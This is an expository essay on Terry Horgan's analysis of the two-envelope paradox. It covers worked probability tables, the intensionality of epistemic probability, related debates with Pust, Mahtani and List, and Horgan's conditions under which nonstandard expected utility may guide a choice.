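# Horgan on the two-envelope paradox and the intensionality of probability

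## The two-envelope problem and the argument for switching

The two-envelope problem is a puzzle in probability and decision theory about a choice between two sealed envelopes. Each holds a whole number of dollars, and one holds twice as much as the other. That is all you know, so you can't tell which holds more. You pick one, and before you open it someone offers to let you swap it for the other. Swapping seems pointless, yet by a short calculation the expected value of the other envelope is a quarter more than the amount in yours, whichever one you picked. The problem is to explain what is wrong with the calculation.

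Puzzles of this kind go back at least to 1943, when the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik wrote about two men who compare neckties and agree that the owner of the better tie will give it to the other. Each man can reason that he will either lose his tie or win a better one, so both think the bet is in their favour. Martin Gardner, who popularised a version with wallets in 1982, admitted that he could show the game was fair but could not clearly say where the players' reasoning went wrong. Barry Nalebuff introduced the version with envelopes at the end of the 1980s, and philosophers have argued about it since the early 1990s.

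Terry Horgan is a philosopher at the University of Arizona whose *Essays on Paradoxes* collects his work on this puzzle and four others. His first paper on the puzzle, *The Two-Envelope Paradox, Nonstandard Expected Utility, and the Intensionality of Probability* (2000), appeared in *Noûs*. In it he called the flaw in the calculation "considerably harder to diagnose than is usually believed".

### Expected utility and the six lines of the argument

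Decision theorists usually compare acts by their expected utility, the sum of an act's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Rain and no rain are the two *states*, the possible conditions that affect the result and that the walker cannot control. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry but means carrying it, and has a utility of 5 in either state. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in the rain and 10 in dry weather. The expected utility is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it at home, so the walker should take it.

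Which act is better depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking dry with free hands 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected payoff, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change which act is better, so one can count in dollars or in cents. The switching argument seems to use this freedom to choose a unit, since it counts every payoff in multiples of the sum in your envelope.

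Each dollar counts as one unit of utility, which sets aside the fact that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many. The probabilities are epistemic, meaning that they are relative to your evidence. The money is already in the envelopes, so a probability of one half reflects only what you do not know.

Write M for the amount in your chosen envelope and O for the amount in the other. The switching argument, as Horgan presents it, then comes to six lines:

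1. Let x be the amount in your envelope, so that M is x.
2. O is either x/2 or 2x.
3. These two possibilities are equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/2.
4. The expected utility of switching is therefore 1/2 × x/2 + 1/2 × 2x = 1.25x.
5. The expected utility of sticking is x.
6. Since 1.25x is more than x, you should switch.

These lines don't depend on the value of x, so you can apparently work through them without opening the envelope. They look even more convincing with a specific amount. In *The Two-envelope Paradox*, Clark and Shackel suppose that one envelope contains £2. The other must then contain either £1 or £4, and the average of those is £2.50.

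### Why the argument must be wrong

Horgan gives three reasons for thinking that the argument is flawed. One is that you plainly have no reason to prefer either envelope. You know the same things about both, except that you picked one of them, and you picked it blindly.

The argument also applies again as soon as you have switched. If x now stands for the amount in your new envelope, the same six lines lead to the conclusion that you should switch back, and then switch again, without end. After two switches you hold the original envelope again, but with two supposed gains of 25 per cent it should be worth 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, times its own value.

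Horgan's remaining reason is a parallel argument for sticking. Let y be the amount in the other envelope. Yours then holds y/2 or 2y with equal probability, so sticking is worth 1.25y and switching is worth only y. This is more damaging than the appeal to symmetry, because a reader could dismiss the feeling of a toss-up as intuition and accept switching, but nobody can follow contradictory advice. Anna Mahtani likewise argues, in her own version of the puzzle, which Fusco's *Diagonal decision theory* (2024) reproduces, that there is more than intuition against the result, because the method that favours switching can also be made to favour sticking.

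### A case with the amounts filled in

An example with numbers helps show where the extra quarter comes from. Suppose someone draws one of three pairs of sums at random ($1 and $2, $2 and $4, or $4 and $8), puts each sum in an envelope and shuffles the envelopes. You know all this, but not which pair was drawn or which envelope you have, so there are six equally likely states. De Canson describes the same six states in *The Paradox of the Two Envelopes* and likens them to an urn case of Horgan's.

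| State | M | O | Gain from switching | O/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | +4 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 1/2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

The amounts under M and the amounts under O each add up to 21, so sticking and switching are both worth 21/6, or 3.5 dollars, as they should be. The last column is also correct. O is double M in three states and half of M in the other three, so the ratio O/M averages 1.25, the figure in line 4 of the argument. But multiplying that ratio by the average of M gives 1.25 × 3.5, or 4.375 dollars, which is more than the 3.5 dollars the other envelope is worth.

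The two results are compatible because, although doubling is a bigger proportional change than halving, the sums that switching doubles are smaller on average than the sums it halves. When M is the smaller amount, it is 1, 2 or 4, which averages 7/3. Switching then doubles your money, so the average gain is 7/3. When M is the larger amount, it is 2, 4 or 8, which averages 14/3. Switching then halves your money, so the average loss is also 7/3. You are as likely to gain as to lose, so the expected gain from switching is zero.

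The result does not depend on the three pairs being equally likely. If the smaller amount averages s, then M averages s when it is the smaller and 2s when it is the larger, so switching gains s on average in the first case and loses s in the second. Clark and Shackel show that the gains and losses cancel state by state. The gain of 4 from swapping (4, 8) is matched by an equally likely loss of 4 from swapping (8, 4), and the same holds for every other pair. Their argument covers any set-up with an upper limit on the amounts, but versions with unlimited amounts raise other difficulties.

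One can also sort the six states by M, the amount in your envelope. If M is 1, switching is certain to gain you 1. If M is 2, the other envelope holds 1 or 4, for an average gain of 0.50, and if M is 4, it holds 2 or 8, for an average gain of 1. If M is 8, switching loses 4. So in five of the six states, you would do well to switch if you opened your envelope and saw the amount. With the envelope closed, you have to count the sixth state as well, and its loss exactly cancels the gains. Weighted by probability, the gains are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6, and the loss is 4/6. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, describes the same pattern over a wider range, where switching gains $1 at the minimum of $1 and loses $100 at the maximum of $200.

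At the two ends of the range, O is not equally likely to be half or double M. If M is 1, O can only be 2, and if M is 8, O can only be 4. It is disputed whether this makes the probabilities in line 3 wrong, since they are correct over the table as a whole.

De Canson also considers the case without the two end states, (1, 2) and (8, 4). M is then 2 or 4, averaging 3, while O is 1, 4, 2 or 8, averaging 3.75, which is 1.25 times as much. You should now switch, and line 4 gives the right answer. M averages 3 whether it is the smaller or the larger amount, so the doublings and halvings start from the same average amount. But the envelopes are no longer alike, because only the other one can contain 1 or 8, and you don't have that information in the original puzzle.

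### Terms for unknown amounts

In the full table, "the amount in your envelope" stands for 1 dollar in one state and for 8 dollars in another. Philosophers of language classify terms by whether they shift in this way. Saul Kripke coined the phrase *rigid designator* for a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. A non-rigid term can pick out different things in different situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* contrasts the name "Hesperus" with the description "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky". Both actually pick out the planet Venus. If cosmic dust had obscured Venus, the description might have picked out Mars, but "Hesperus", as we use the name, would still refer to Venus.

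In another example, de Canson's sister Agatha and her friend Camilla come to tea, and her chocolate bar disappears while she is filling the teapot. "The culprit" refers to Agatha in one state and to Camilla in the other. De Canson wonders whether to say something. If she does, either guest would give her a chocolate in return, but she will be mortified at having spoken if the culprit is Camilla. She can assign a probability to each state and a utility to each result, and calculate as the walker did with the umbrella, even though "the culprit" is non-rigid.

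Unlike numerals such as "4", the description "the amount in your envelope" is not rigid. The letter x might abbreviate that description or name the number actually in the envelope, and Horgan's diagnosis depends a good deal on which is meant. Ackermans counts five interpretations of the switching argument in Horgan's paper, each with its own diagnosis.

Calculating with a letter that stands for an unknown amount often works, so the paradox is no reason to avoid it altogether. Let x be the smaller of the two amounts, instead of the amount in your envelope. M is then x or 2x with equal probability, O is 2x or x, and both acts are worth 1.5x. In the table the smaller amount averages 7/3, and 1.5 × 7/3 is 3.5, the correct value. Ackermans gives another calculation that works, which uses the total in both envelopes as the unit. Each envelope holds one third or two thirds of the total with equal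 probability, so each act is worth half the total. The total in the table averages 7, and half of that is again 3.5. Even the sum in line 4 is sometimes right. Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004), in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, fully accept the comparison of 1.25x with x when a fair coin decides whether you get double or half of what is in a sealed envelope.

Hardly anyone in this literature doubts that switching is pointless in the ordinary finite case, and a table like the one above confirms it. Schwitzgebel and Dever complain that earlier writers had clarified the decision itself but had done little to explain what is wrong with the absurd calculation. The disagreement is over which step of that calculation fails and why the same reasoning succeeds with the coin.

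## Horgan's claim that epistemic probability is intensional

When Horgan took up the puzzle, most writers blamed line 3 of the switching argument, which makes O as likely to be half of M as twice M. In a follow-up paper, published in Brogaard and Smith's *Rationality and Irrationality* (2001), he lists eight discussions that fault these probabilities. Horgan thinks the probabilities are correct, and he defends them with the general claim that the probability of a statement about an amount depends on how the statement describes that amount.

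### The case against one half

Frank Jackson, Peter Menzies and Graham Oppy argued against line 3 in 1994. On de Canson's account of their paper, people accept the line because they believe more generally that, whatever amount x one envelope holds, the other is equally likely to hold 2x or x/2. Horgan calls this general claim the Asymmetrical Symmetry Condition. Jackson, Menzies and Oppy reject it because there is a largest and a smallest amount that an envelope could hold.

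The two ends of the 1-2-4-8 example support them, since an M of 1 or 8 leaves only one possibility for O. Even for the middle amounts, O is equally likely to be double or half of M only because the three pairs of sums are equally likely. Suppose instead that the pair $1 and $2 has a probability of 1/2, the pair $2 and $4 has 3/10, and the pair $4 and $8 has 1/5. Then the probability that you have $2 and the other envelope contains $1 is 0.25, and the probability that you have $2 and the other contains $4 is 0.15. So if M is 2, the probability that O is half of it is 0.25/0.40, or 5/8.

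If the sums are in whole dollars, the general claim is false even without an upper limit. No odd number is twice a whole number, so if M is 7, you must have the smaller sum and O must be 14. The claim is still false if fractions of a dollar are allowed and there is no smallest or largest amount. Doubling and halving would be equally likely at every amount only if each pair of sums were as likely as the next pair up. Infinitely many pairs would then have the same probability, and those probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of 1.

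These arguments refute line 3 if line 1 means "suppose that M is some particular amount, and call it x". The probabilities would then be conditional on that amount, and for many amounts they are not one half. But line 3 could also mean only that the states in which O is twice M have a total probability of one half. This is true because you chose blindly, so whichever pair of sums is in the envelopes, you are as likely to have picked the smaller as the larger. For the unequally likely pairs above, the three states in which O is twice M have probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to one half.

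De Canson also defends the probabilities, but her argument has a gap. She replaces the general claim with the weaker claim that *if* O could be either half or double a given amount in your envelope, the two are equally likely. She says this follows from the puzzle's set-up, but the case in which the probability came to 5/8 is a counterexample. She is more convincing when she denies that limits on the amounts cause the trouble. The full table and her version without the two end states both have limits, but only her version favours switching.

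### Horgan's defence of the probabilities

Horgan works with a longer version of the same table, which he calls the urn case. An urn holds equal numbers of slips for each ordered pair of neighbouring amounts in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Someone draws a slip at random and puts the first amount in your envelope and the second in the other. There are ten pairs, so there are ten states, each with probability 1/10. O is half of M in five of them and twice M in the other five, which gives the two halves of line 3.

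This count includes the ends of the series, where Jackson and his co-authors found their counterexamples. If M is 32, O is certain to be 16. Horgan doesn't need to deny this, because the certain doubling at the bottom of the series balances the certain halving at the top.

If M is in fact 8 in the smaller example but you don't know it, your evidence supports "O is twice M" to degree one half. Replacing "M" with "8" gives "O is twice 8", which your evidence does not support at all, since no pair in that example includes 16. Horgan therefore calls epistemic probability *intensional*, meaning that replacing one term with another for the same thing can turn a true statement of probability into a false one.

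Horgan illustrates the claim with the urn case, supposing that M contains 16. The probability that M contains the actual quantity in M is 1, but the probability that M contains 16 is only 1/5, because M is 16 in two of the ten states. Likewise, the probability that O contains half the actual quantity in M is 1/2, but the probability that it contains 8 is only 1/5. He thinks this should not surprise us much, because epistemic probability depends on the information you have, much as rational belief does. A person can believe something of a thing under one description and doubt it under another.

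A sceptic could accept these figures and see nothing unusual in them. In ordinary probability theory, M and O are quantities that vary from state to state. "O is twice M" is true in half of the states and "O is 16" in a different set of states, so their probabilities differ. The physical chances before the draw differ in the same way. To get a more interesting result, Horgan needs a term for the amount in your envelope whose value does not vary from state to state.

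### Two readings of x

On one of the five construals that Ackermans counts in Horgan's paper, x refers to different amounts in different states. De Canson quotes Horgan's verdict that the calculation is then "bogus", because x has no constant referent throughout. Line 4 adds its two terms as if x were the same amount in both. In the 1-2-4-8 example, however, M averages 14/3 where O is half of M and 7/3 where O is double M. With these averages, switching is worth 1/2 × 7/3 + 1/2 × 14/3, or 3.5 dollars, which is the correct value.

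De Canson used the example of the missing chocolate bar to show that a term can shift its reference harmlessly, and finds the same with the envelopes. Suppose the chooser describes the payoffs of sticking as "the smallest amount" in one state and "the largest amount" in the other. "The amount in M" then refers to different sums in the two states, but sticking and switching still have equal expected payoffs. This doesn't justify line 4, which requires x to be a single amount so that x/2 and 2x can be added.

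On the construal that Horgan adopts as his own, x is short for "the actual quantity in M", and the word "actual" makes the description rigid. If M really holds 16, the phrase refers to 16 even when we talk about how the draw might have gone differently. Horgan then rewrites the ten states of the urn case with this phrase. The list begins "The actual quantity in M = 1 & O contains 2" and ends with 32 against 16. You cannot tell which of the ten statements is true, so each has an epistemic probability of 1/10. In five of them O contains half the actual quantity in M, and in five it contains double, so the total is again one half each. (Horgan says that the ten statements are probabilistically independent. They are not, but they exclude one another, and the addition requires only that.)

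Line 3 is then true even though x has a single referent throughout. Horgan says the point carries over directly to the original puzzle. There you have no urn, but your information still settles that O is as likely to be twice the actual quantity in M as half of it, even though it doesn't settle how likely M is to be 16 or any other particular sum.

### Canonical and noncanonical specifications

Both "16" and "the actual quantity in M" are rigid, so rigidity cannot explain why they behave differently in statements of probability. Horgan explains the difference by what you know. A specification of a state or a payoff is *canonical* if you know, from your total information, which item it refers to, and *noncanonical* if you don't. For most people "16 dollars" is a canonical specification of a payoff, but "the actual quantity in M" is noncanonical while the envelope is closed.

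In the 2000 paper Horgan also used invented names, calling the larger of the two actual amounts "Heidi" and the smaller "Lois". De Canson uses these names to argue that the distinction is unclear. "Heidi" is rigid, but you can't tell from it how much money you would get. She argues that we can't define a canonical term as one whose referent you know, because she knows that "Heidi" refers to the larger amount. She also considers requiring that a person can always tell when two canonical terms refer to the same number. That seems too strict, since someone can understand "17" but be unable to read "XVII".

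The example of Roman numerals is a minor problem for Horgan, because he defines canonical terms relative to a person's information, so "XVII" can be canonical for one reader and noncanonical for another. The example of "Heidi" is more awkward, because his definition depends on the loose notion of "knowing which amount" a term refers to. A practical test would probably be enough for the envelopes: a term is canonical if it enables you to count out the money, as "sixteen dollars" does and "Heidi" does not. The right test for payoffs that nobody can count is less obvious.

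### Probabilities for impossible statements

Suppose again that M holds 16. On Horgan's reading, "the actual quantity in M" refers to 16, so "the actual quantity in M is 8" could not have been true however the draw had gone. Philosophers call such a statement metaphysically impossible. Yet it has an epistemic probability of 1/5, because nothing you know rules it out. Eight of Horgan's ten statements are metaphysically impossible, and their probabilities add up to 4/5.

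By the time of *Essays on Paradoxes* (2017), Horgan had made this consequence explicit and described the contexts of epistemic probability as "weakly hyper-intensional". A context is *hyperintensional* if swapping necessarily equivalent expressions can change whether a statement is true. The examples from 2001 already meet this definition. If M holds 16, "O contains half the actual quantity in M" and "O contains 8" are true in exactly the same possible circumstances, but their probabilities are 1/2 and 1/5. The examples do not support the much stronger thesis that probability can also differ between statements that a person can see to be equivalent by reasoning alone.

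Physical chance seems to differ from epistemic probability here. Salmón (2019) says in *Impossible Odds* that almost all philosophers of probability hold that an outcome with a positive chance must be metaphysically possible, though he offers counterexamples. On the majority view, "the actual quantity in M is 8" never had a chance of being true if M in fact holds 16. Horgan can accept this, since his claim is about what a person's evidence supports.

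### Evidential support and rational belief

In the 2001 paper Horgan took no position on what epistemic probability is. He insisted only that there are objective facts about it, including that it obeys the axioms of probability theory. He had to say more in an exchange with Joel Pust over the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and before the second waking they erase her memory of the first. Beauty knows all this. The question is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

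Horgan's answer is one third. Beauty first sets aside her knowledge that she is awake now. That leaves four combinations of day and coin toss, each with a preliminary probability of 1/4. She then takes that knowledge into account, which eliminates "today is Tuesday and the coin landed heads", because she would be asleep in that case. The three remaining combinations are equally likely, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

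Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, objected that this argument neglects important facts about epistemic probability. For Pust, an epistemic probability is the degree of belief that would be rational in some possible epistemic situation. Beauty must be awake now in any situation where she considers what day it is now. So the probability that she is awake now is always 1, "Tuesday and heads" has probability 0 from the start, and she has nothing to update on.

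Horgan replied that it doesn't matter whether Beauty could ever be in such a situation. An epistemic probability measures how strongly a body of information supports a statement, and the rest of Beauty's information supports "Tuesday and heads" to degree 1/4. In *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge* (2013), Pust answered that degrees of support must still constrain what it is rational to believe. He argued that the most plausible account of support contradicts essential parts of Horgan's argument on any of the three major accounts of indexical thought (thoughts about "now" or "I"). *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II* (Horgan 2015) again defended the method of setting old evidence aside and then updating on it. *Essays on Paradoxes* contains a new essay on epistemic probability, in which Horgan sets out the views he reached through his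 work on the paradoxes.

Pust's objection is serious for Horgan's general theory, but it barely affects the claim about envelopes, because a person choosing between envelopes does not have to set any knowledge aside. Given that person's total information, "O is twice the actual quantity in M" has a probability of one half, which is also the rational degree of belief in it. Horgan even remarks that intensionality should least surprise people who think that epistemic probability just is rational degree of belief.

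### Mahtani on opaque credence

Anna Mahtani, who had worked with Horgan on Sleeping Beauty, reaches a similar conclusion about probability from examples with names. She summarises her book on credence, a person's degree of belief, in *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (Mahtani, 2024). If Tom doesn't know that George Orwell and Eric Blair are the same man, he can have a high credence that Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Blair is. Mahtani calls claims about credence *opaque*, by which she means hyperintensional.

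She supports the thesis with considerations about betting and choice, omniscience, and conditionalization (the rule for revising credences in light of new evidence). Tom, for example, would pay much more for a betting ticket that wins if Orwell is a writer than for one that wins if Blair is, although both tickets win in the same circumstances. A theory that gave him a single credence for both would need another explanation for his choices.

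The main opposing view is Guise Russellianism, which philosophers of language take seriously as a view of belief. It holds that anyone who believes that Orwell is a writer thereby believes that Blair is a writer. Mahtani tries several ways of extending it to credence, and argues that each either leads back to opacity or has serious problems. David Chalmers had already argued in 2011 against the related idea that credences are in propositions made up of the objects and properties they are about. He defends that argument in *Referentialism and the objects of credence* (Chalmers).

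Mahtani thinks that chance is intensional but not hyperintensional, and Horgan's urn illustrates the difference. If M in fact holds 16, then "M contains 16" and "M contains the actual quantity in M" are true in the same possible circumstances. Before the draw, both had a chance of 1/5. But your credence in the second sentence should be 1, since you can work out it is true without knowing anything about the draw.

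Recent work in the theory of evidence also supports Horgan's claim. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) develops a rule for cases in which learning that something is true also changes our view of what makes it true. Under this rule, two statements true in the same possible worlds can justify different revisions of belief. Yablo's reason concerns what makes statements true, so it doesn't depend on names or descriptions of unknown amounts.

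### Keeping opaque credences coherent

Opacity is hard to reconcile with the usual mathematics of probability, which assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds. If the worlds are metaphysically possible, "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" correspond to the same set and must have the same probability; Horgan's eight impossible statements all correspond to the empty set, whose probability is zero. He also wants epistemic probability to obey the axioms, so he needs worlds of another kind.

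In *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, List (2023) shows how to construct them. He starts with a set of sentences, each with a negation. A set of these sentences is *tenable* for a person if, roughly, the person cannot currently show it to be inconsistent. A "world" is a tenable set that contains either each sentence or its negation. Credences are ordinary probabilities over these worlds.

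For Tom, the sentences "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" give four worlds. He might give 0.05 to the world where both are writers, 0.75 to the one where only Orwell is, 0.05 to the one where only Blair is, and 0.15 to the one where neither is. His credence is then 0.8 that Orwell is a writer and 0.1 that Blair is, as in List's example. The four numbers add up to 1, so he has broken no rule of probability. The same method lets a mathematician give Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, a credence below 1 even if it is a necessary truth. In the urn case, it would turn Horgan's ten statements into ten worlds with a probability of 1/10 each, whether or not they are metaphysically possible.

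List considers the objection that this makes possibility too subjective, since each person has a private set of worlds. He replies that we can still compare the sets of people who use the same sentences. One person's set may include all of another's worlds. If neither set includes the other, we can combine them.

In her *Replies to commentators* (2024), Mahtani welcomes List's framework as the kind of thing she was looking for, but raises some difficulties. List requires that any tenable set can be extended to a tenable set that settles every sentence. But someone may see no conflict between the axioms of arithmetic and the denial of a difficult theorem, yet be able to find a contradiction in any set that contains both and settles every other sentence. Mahtani also asks how to translate between List's abstract sentences and English, where what a sentence says can depend on context.

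Her remaining question is what rationality requires if a person's whims can decide which sets are tenable. The urn case leaves little room for whims, because the slips determine both the ten possibilities and their probabilities. The original puzzle has no slips, and List's axioms allow you to be 90 per cent confident that O is twice M. One half is the right probability only because your evidence is the same for both envelopes.

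## Nonstandard expected utility and when it may guide a choice

If the probabilities in line 3 are correct, the mistake in the switching argument must come later, and Horgan places it at the very end. On his account, x really is an expected utility of sticking and 1.25x is one of switching, but neither is the kind that a rational person has to maximise.

### Several expected utilities for one act

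In *The two envelope paradox and the foundations of rational decision theory* (2001, in Brogaard and Smith's volume), Horgan calls an expected utility *standard* if the calculation specifies its states and payoffs canonically, for instance in numbers of dollars. It is *nonstandard* if the calculation uses a noncanonical term, such as "the actual quantity in M".

The two can differ because epistemic probability is intensional. In Horgan's urn case with 16 dollars in M, line 4 assigns a probability of 1/2 each to "O contains half the actual quantity in M" and "O contains double the actual quantity in M", but "O contains 8" and "O contains 32" have probabilities of only 1/5 and 1/10. The payoffs therefore have a probability of 1/2 each only under the noncanonical description.

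Suppose also that O holds 32. The standard expected utility of either act is 9.3 dollars, the average over the ten states. The nonstandard ones depend on the unit:

| Unit | Sticking | Switching | The same in dollars | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 1.25 | 16 and 20 | Switching |
| O | 1.25 | 1 | 40 and 32 | Sticking |
| The smaller amount | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 and 24 | Neither |
| The total, M + O | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 and 24 | Neither |

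You can't work out the dollar figures with the envelopes closed, because you don't know what the unit is worth. You can work out the ratios, but they conflict. Horgan sees no contradiction here, since the rows give different kinds of expected utility. The summary of Horgan's *Essays on Paradoxes* likewise says that the same acts can have several nonstandard expected utilities that rank them in incompatible ways.

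The first row may not give an expected utility at all. Its figure for sticking, 16, is what the envelope actually contains. Ackermans notes that an expected value is an average over possible amounts and equals the actual amount only by coincidence. If you know that the envelopes hold $50 and $100, yours has an expected value of $75, which is in neither envelope. But he also makes sense of the row with a two-state model, in which M is always one unit and O is either two units or half a unit. In that model, the reasoning correctly gives O an expected value of 1.25 units, but whether anyone should act on that result remains open.

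Horgan answers that the rule of maximising expected utility applies only to standard expected utility. The switching argument uses the unqualified phrase "expected utility", so a reader assumes that the rule covers line 6. The argument equivocates, and its false step is the assumption that you ought to maximise expected utility in units of M.

### Why Horgan does not ban the nonstandard kind

Horgan can't simply tell people to ignore nonstandard expected utilities, because the usual argument that the envelopes are equally good depends on them. In that argument, z is the smaller amount and both acts are worth 1.5z, but you don't know what z is.

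De Canson reproduces a version from the 2000 paper that calls the larger amount Heidi and the smaller amount Lois. You hold Heidi in one state and Lois in the other, and the other envelope holds the remaining amount. Each state has a probability of 1/2, so sticking and switching are both worth half of Heidi plus half of Lois, which is 24 dollars if the envelopes contain 16 and 32, as in the table. This version avoids the complaint that z might stand for a different sum in each state, since Heidi and Lois are the same two sums in both states and only their places change.

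Horgan thinks the original puzzle also has no standard expected utilities. Countless probability distributions over the amounts fit what you know, and he thinks it would be irrational to pick one over the others, though some theorists would let you start with almost any of them. If Horgan is right, a nonstandard calculation is the only expected-utility calculation you have.

### The coin-flip case

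In other problems, the calculation in units of M is a good guide. Philosophers usually trace the best-known one to a 1992 article by James Cargile. Someone puts a sum of money in M and gives it to you. If a fair coin then lands heads, double that sum goes into O; if it lands tails, half goes in. You may keep M or switch to O.

You should switch. If M holds $2, you risk $1 for an even chance of winning $2, and de Canson says you should surely take that bet. The same is true of any other sum, since you either lose half of it or double it. If M is equally likely to be 2 or 4, you face the 1-2-4-8 example without its two end states. Sticking is then worth 3 and switching 3.75, or 1.25 times as much. In Horgan's longer example, M is equally likely to be 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, so sticking is worth 12.4 and switching 15.5, which is again 1.25 times as much.

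You should switch only once. After switching, you could reason that the envelope you gave up is equally likely to hold double or half of what you have now, but this calculation, in units of O, gives bad advice here. Calculations in units of the total or with Heidi and Lois also give bad advice. You are still equally likely to hold the larger or the smaller amount, so both methods produce a tie, even though you should keep what you have.

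All the ratios in the table are therefore the same in the coin-flip case as in the original problem. In both, O is double M with probability 1/2 and half of M with probability 1/2. But the first row is right only for the coin-flip case, and the last two rows are right only for the original problem. A rule based only on the two states, their probabilities and their payoffs in some unit cannot distinguish the problems, so it would have to permit the 1.25 calculation in both or forbid it in both. An adequate principle must also use something else the chooser knows.

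The timing of the coin toss doesn't matter. De Canson notes that your situation is the same whether the money goes into O before or after you enter the room. Either way, you know that someone settled M without regard to O and then derived O from M by a fair toss.

### The principle of 2000

Horgan's principle uses the standard probability distributions that he calls *rationally eligible*, meaning roughly that they don't conflict with your total information. It may still be wrong to adopt one eligible distribution over the others. The principle also needs a *ratio-scale ordering*, a ranking that fixes how many times better one act is than another.

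Let δ be a noncanonical term for some amount, and suppose that at least one standard distribution is rationally eligible. Then rationality requires you to maximise expected utility in terms of δ if and only if exactly one ratio-scale ordering of the acts meets both of these conditions:

1. Under every eligible standard distribution, the standard expected utilities of the acts follow that ordering.
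2. The expected utilities in terms of δ follow it too, and your information is enough to determine how they rank the acts.

Horgan restated the principle in this form in 2001. He made explicit the last part of condition 2, which he had taken for granted in 2000.

In the original problem, the two acts are worth the same under every eligible distribution with a finite average, so the required ratio is 1 to 1. In the 1-2-4-8 example, each act is worth 3.5 if the three pairs are equally likely, and 2.85 if their probabilities are 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5. The principle permits calculations that use the smaller amount or the total, because they give the required ratio, and forbids those in units of M or O, because they don't.

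In the coin-flip case the required ratio is 1 to 1.25. If M is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the expected values of the two envelopes are 3 and 3.75. If M is 2 with probability 3/4 and 4 otherwise, they are 2.5 and 3.125. Only the calculation in units of M gives the required ratio, so the principle sorts both problems correctly.

It needs the restriction to finite averages, however. Ackermans describes someone who tosses a coin, biased 2 to 1 towards tails, until it lands heads, and puts $2ⁿ into an envelope if that took n tosses. The one-toss case contributes 2/3 of a dollar to the average, the two-toss case 8/9 and the three-toss case 32/27. The contributions keep growing, so the average is infinite. If M might have been filled in this way, one eligible distribution gives both acts in the coin-flip case infinite value, and their values are no longer in the ratio 1 to 1.25. Condition 1 then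 fails in a problem where Horgan wants to allow the calculation. He could exclude such distributions because the amount of money in the world is finite, but the principle as he states it doesn't exclude them.

A more basic worry is that to apply the principle, you must already know how the acts compare under every eligible standard distribution. Once you know that, you know which act to choose, and the nonstandard calculation only repeats the answer. It may still save work, since two states are easier to handle than ten. But Horgan considers this shortcut less important than the use of nonstandard expected utility where standard expected utilities don't exist. In the original puzzle, you don't need nonstandard expected utility, because you can observe that sticking and switching come out equal whichever distribution is correct.

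### The changes of 2001

Horgan soon became dissatisfied with the principle for reasons of his own. He acknowledged some faults in a note added while the 2000 paper was in press. By the time of the paper in Brogaard and Smith's volume, he had found others and thought the principle inadequate in four ways.

The principle covers only problems with at least one eligible standard distribution, and Horgan believes that a sensible choice is possible without any. His example adds to the original puzzle a reliable source, who tells you that if you learned the amount in M, you would think O equally likely to be double or half of it, and that the same holds with the envelopes reversed. M can't be 1, because you would then know that O was 2, and O can't be 1 for the same reason. But then M can't be 2 either, since you would know that O was 4, and so on through every amount. The surprise examination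 paradox uses the same reasoning, with pupils who expect a surprise test next week ruling out Friday, then Thursday, and finally the whole week. Every amount ends up with probability zero, so no standard distribution fits the information. Horgan still holds that the problem is coherent and that the envelopes are equally good.

Horgan can't fix the principle by dropping the requirement that an eligible distribution exist. If none exists, condition 1 is trivially true because nothing can violate it. The principle would then require you to maximise expected utility in units of M, in units of O and in terms of the smaller amount, all at once.

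Much depends on this example, because it is Horgan's clearest case of a choice that standard distributions can't settle, but it is open to doubt. Suppose you begin with the six states of the 1-2-4-8 example and read the source's statement as being about what you would have thought before hearing it. You can then infer that M and O are both middle amounts, which leaves two states, (2, 4) and (4, 2), and each act is worth 3 dollars. The statement rules out every standard distribution only if it also covers what you would think *after* hearing it, and in that case it is not clear that you could accept it as true. Horgan declines to solve the surprise examination paradox and says that he doesn't need to. But if the right solution is that you can't rationally accept such an announcement, his example fails.

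His next criticism is more persuasive. Condition 2 requires only that the nonstandard ranking agree with the standard one, and they might agree by luck. Horgan wanted the fact that an act maximises a given expected utility to be a reason for choosing it. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin decides how someone fills the envelopes. On heads, M gets $2 or $10 with equal probability and O gets double. On tails, M gets $6 and O gets $3. Sticking is worth $6 and switching $7.50, so the 1.25 calculation is exactly right, and the principle of 2000 allows it. If the $10 is changed to $12, the calculation in units of M still gives 1.25, but sticking is worth $6.50 and switching $8.50, a ratio of about 1.31, so the calculation was right in the first case only because of the amounts chosen.

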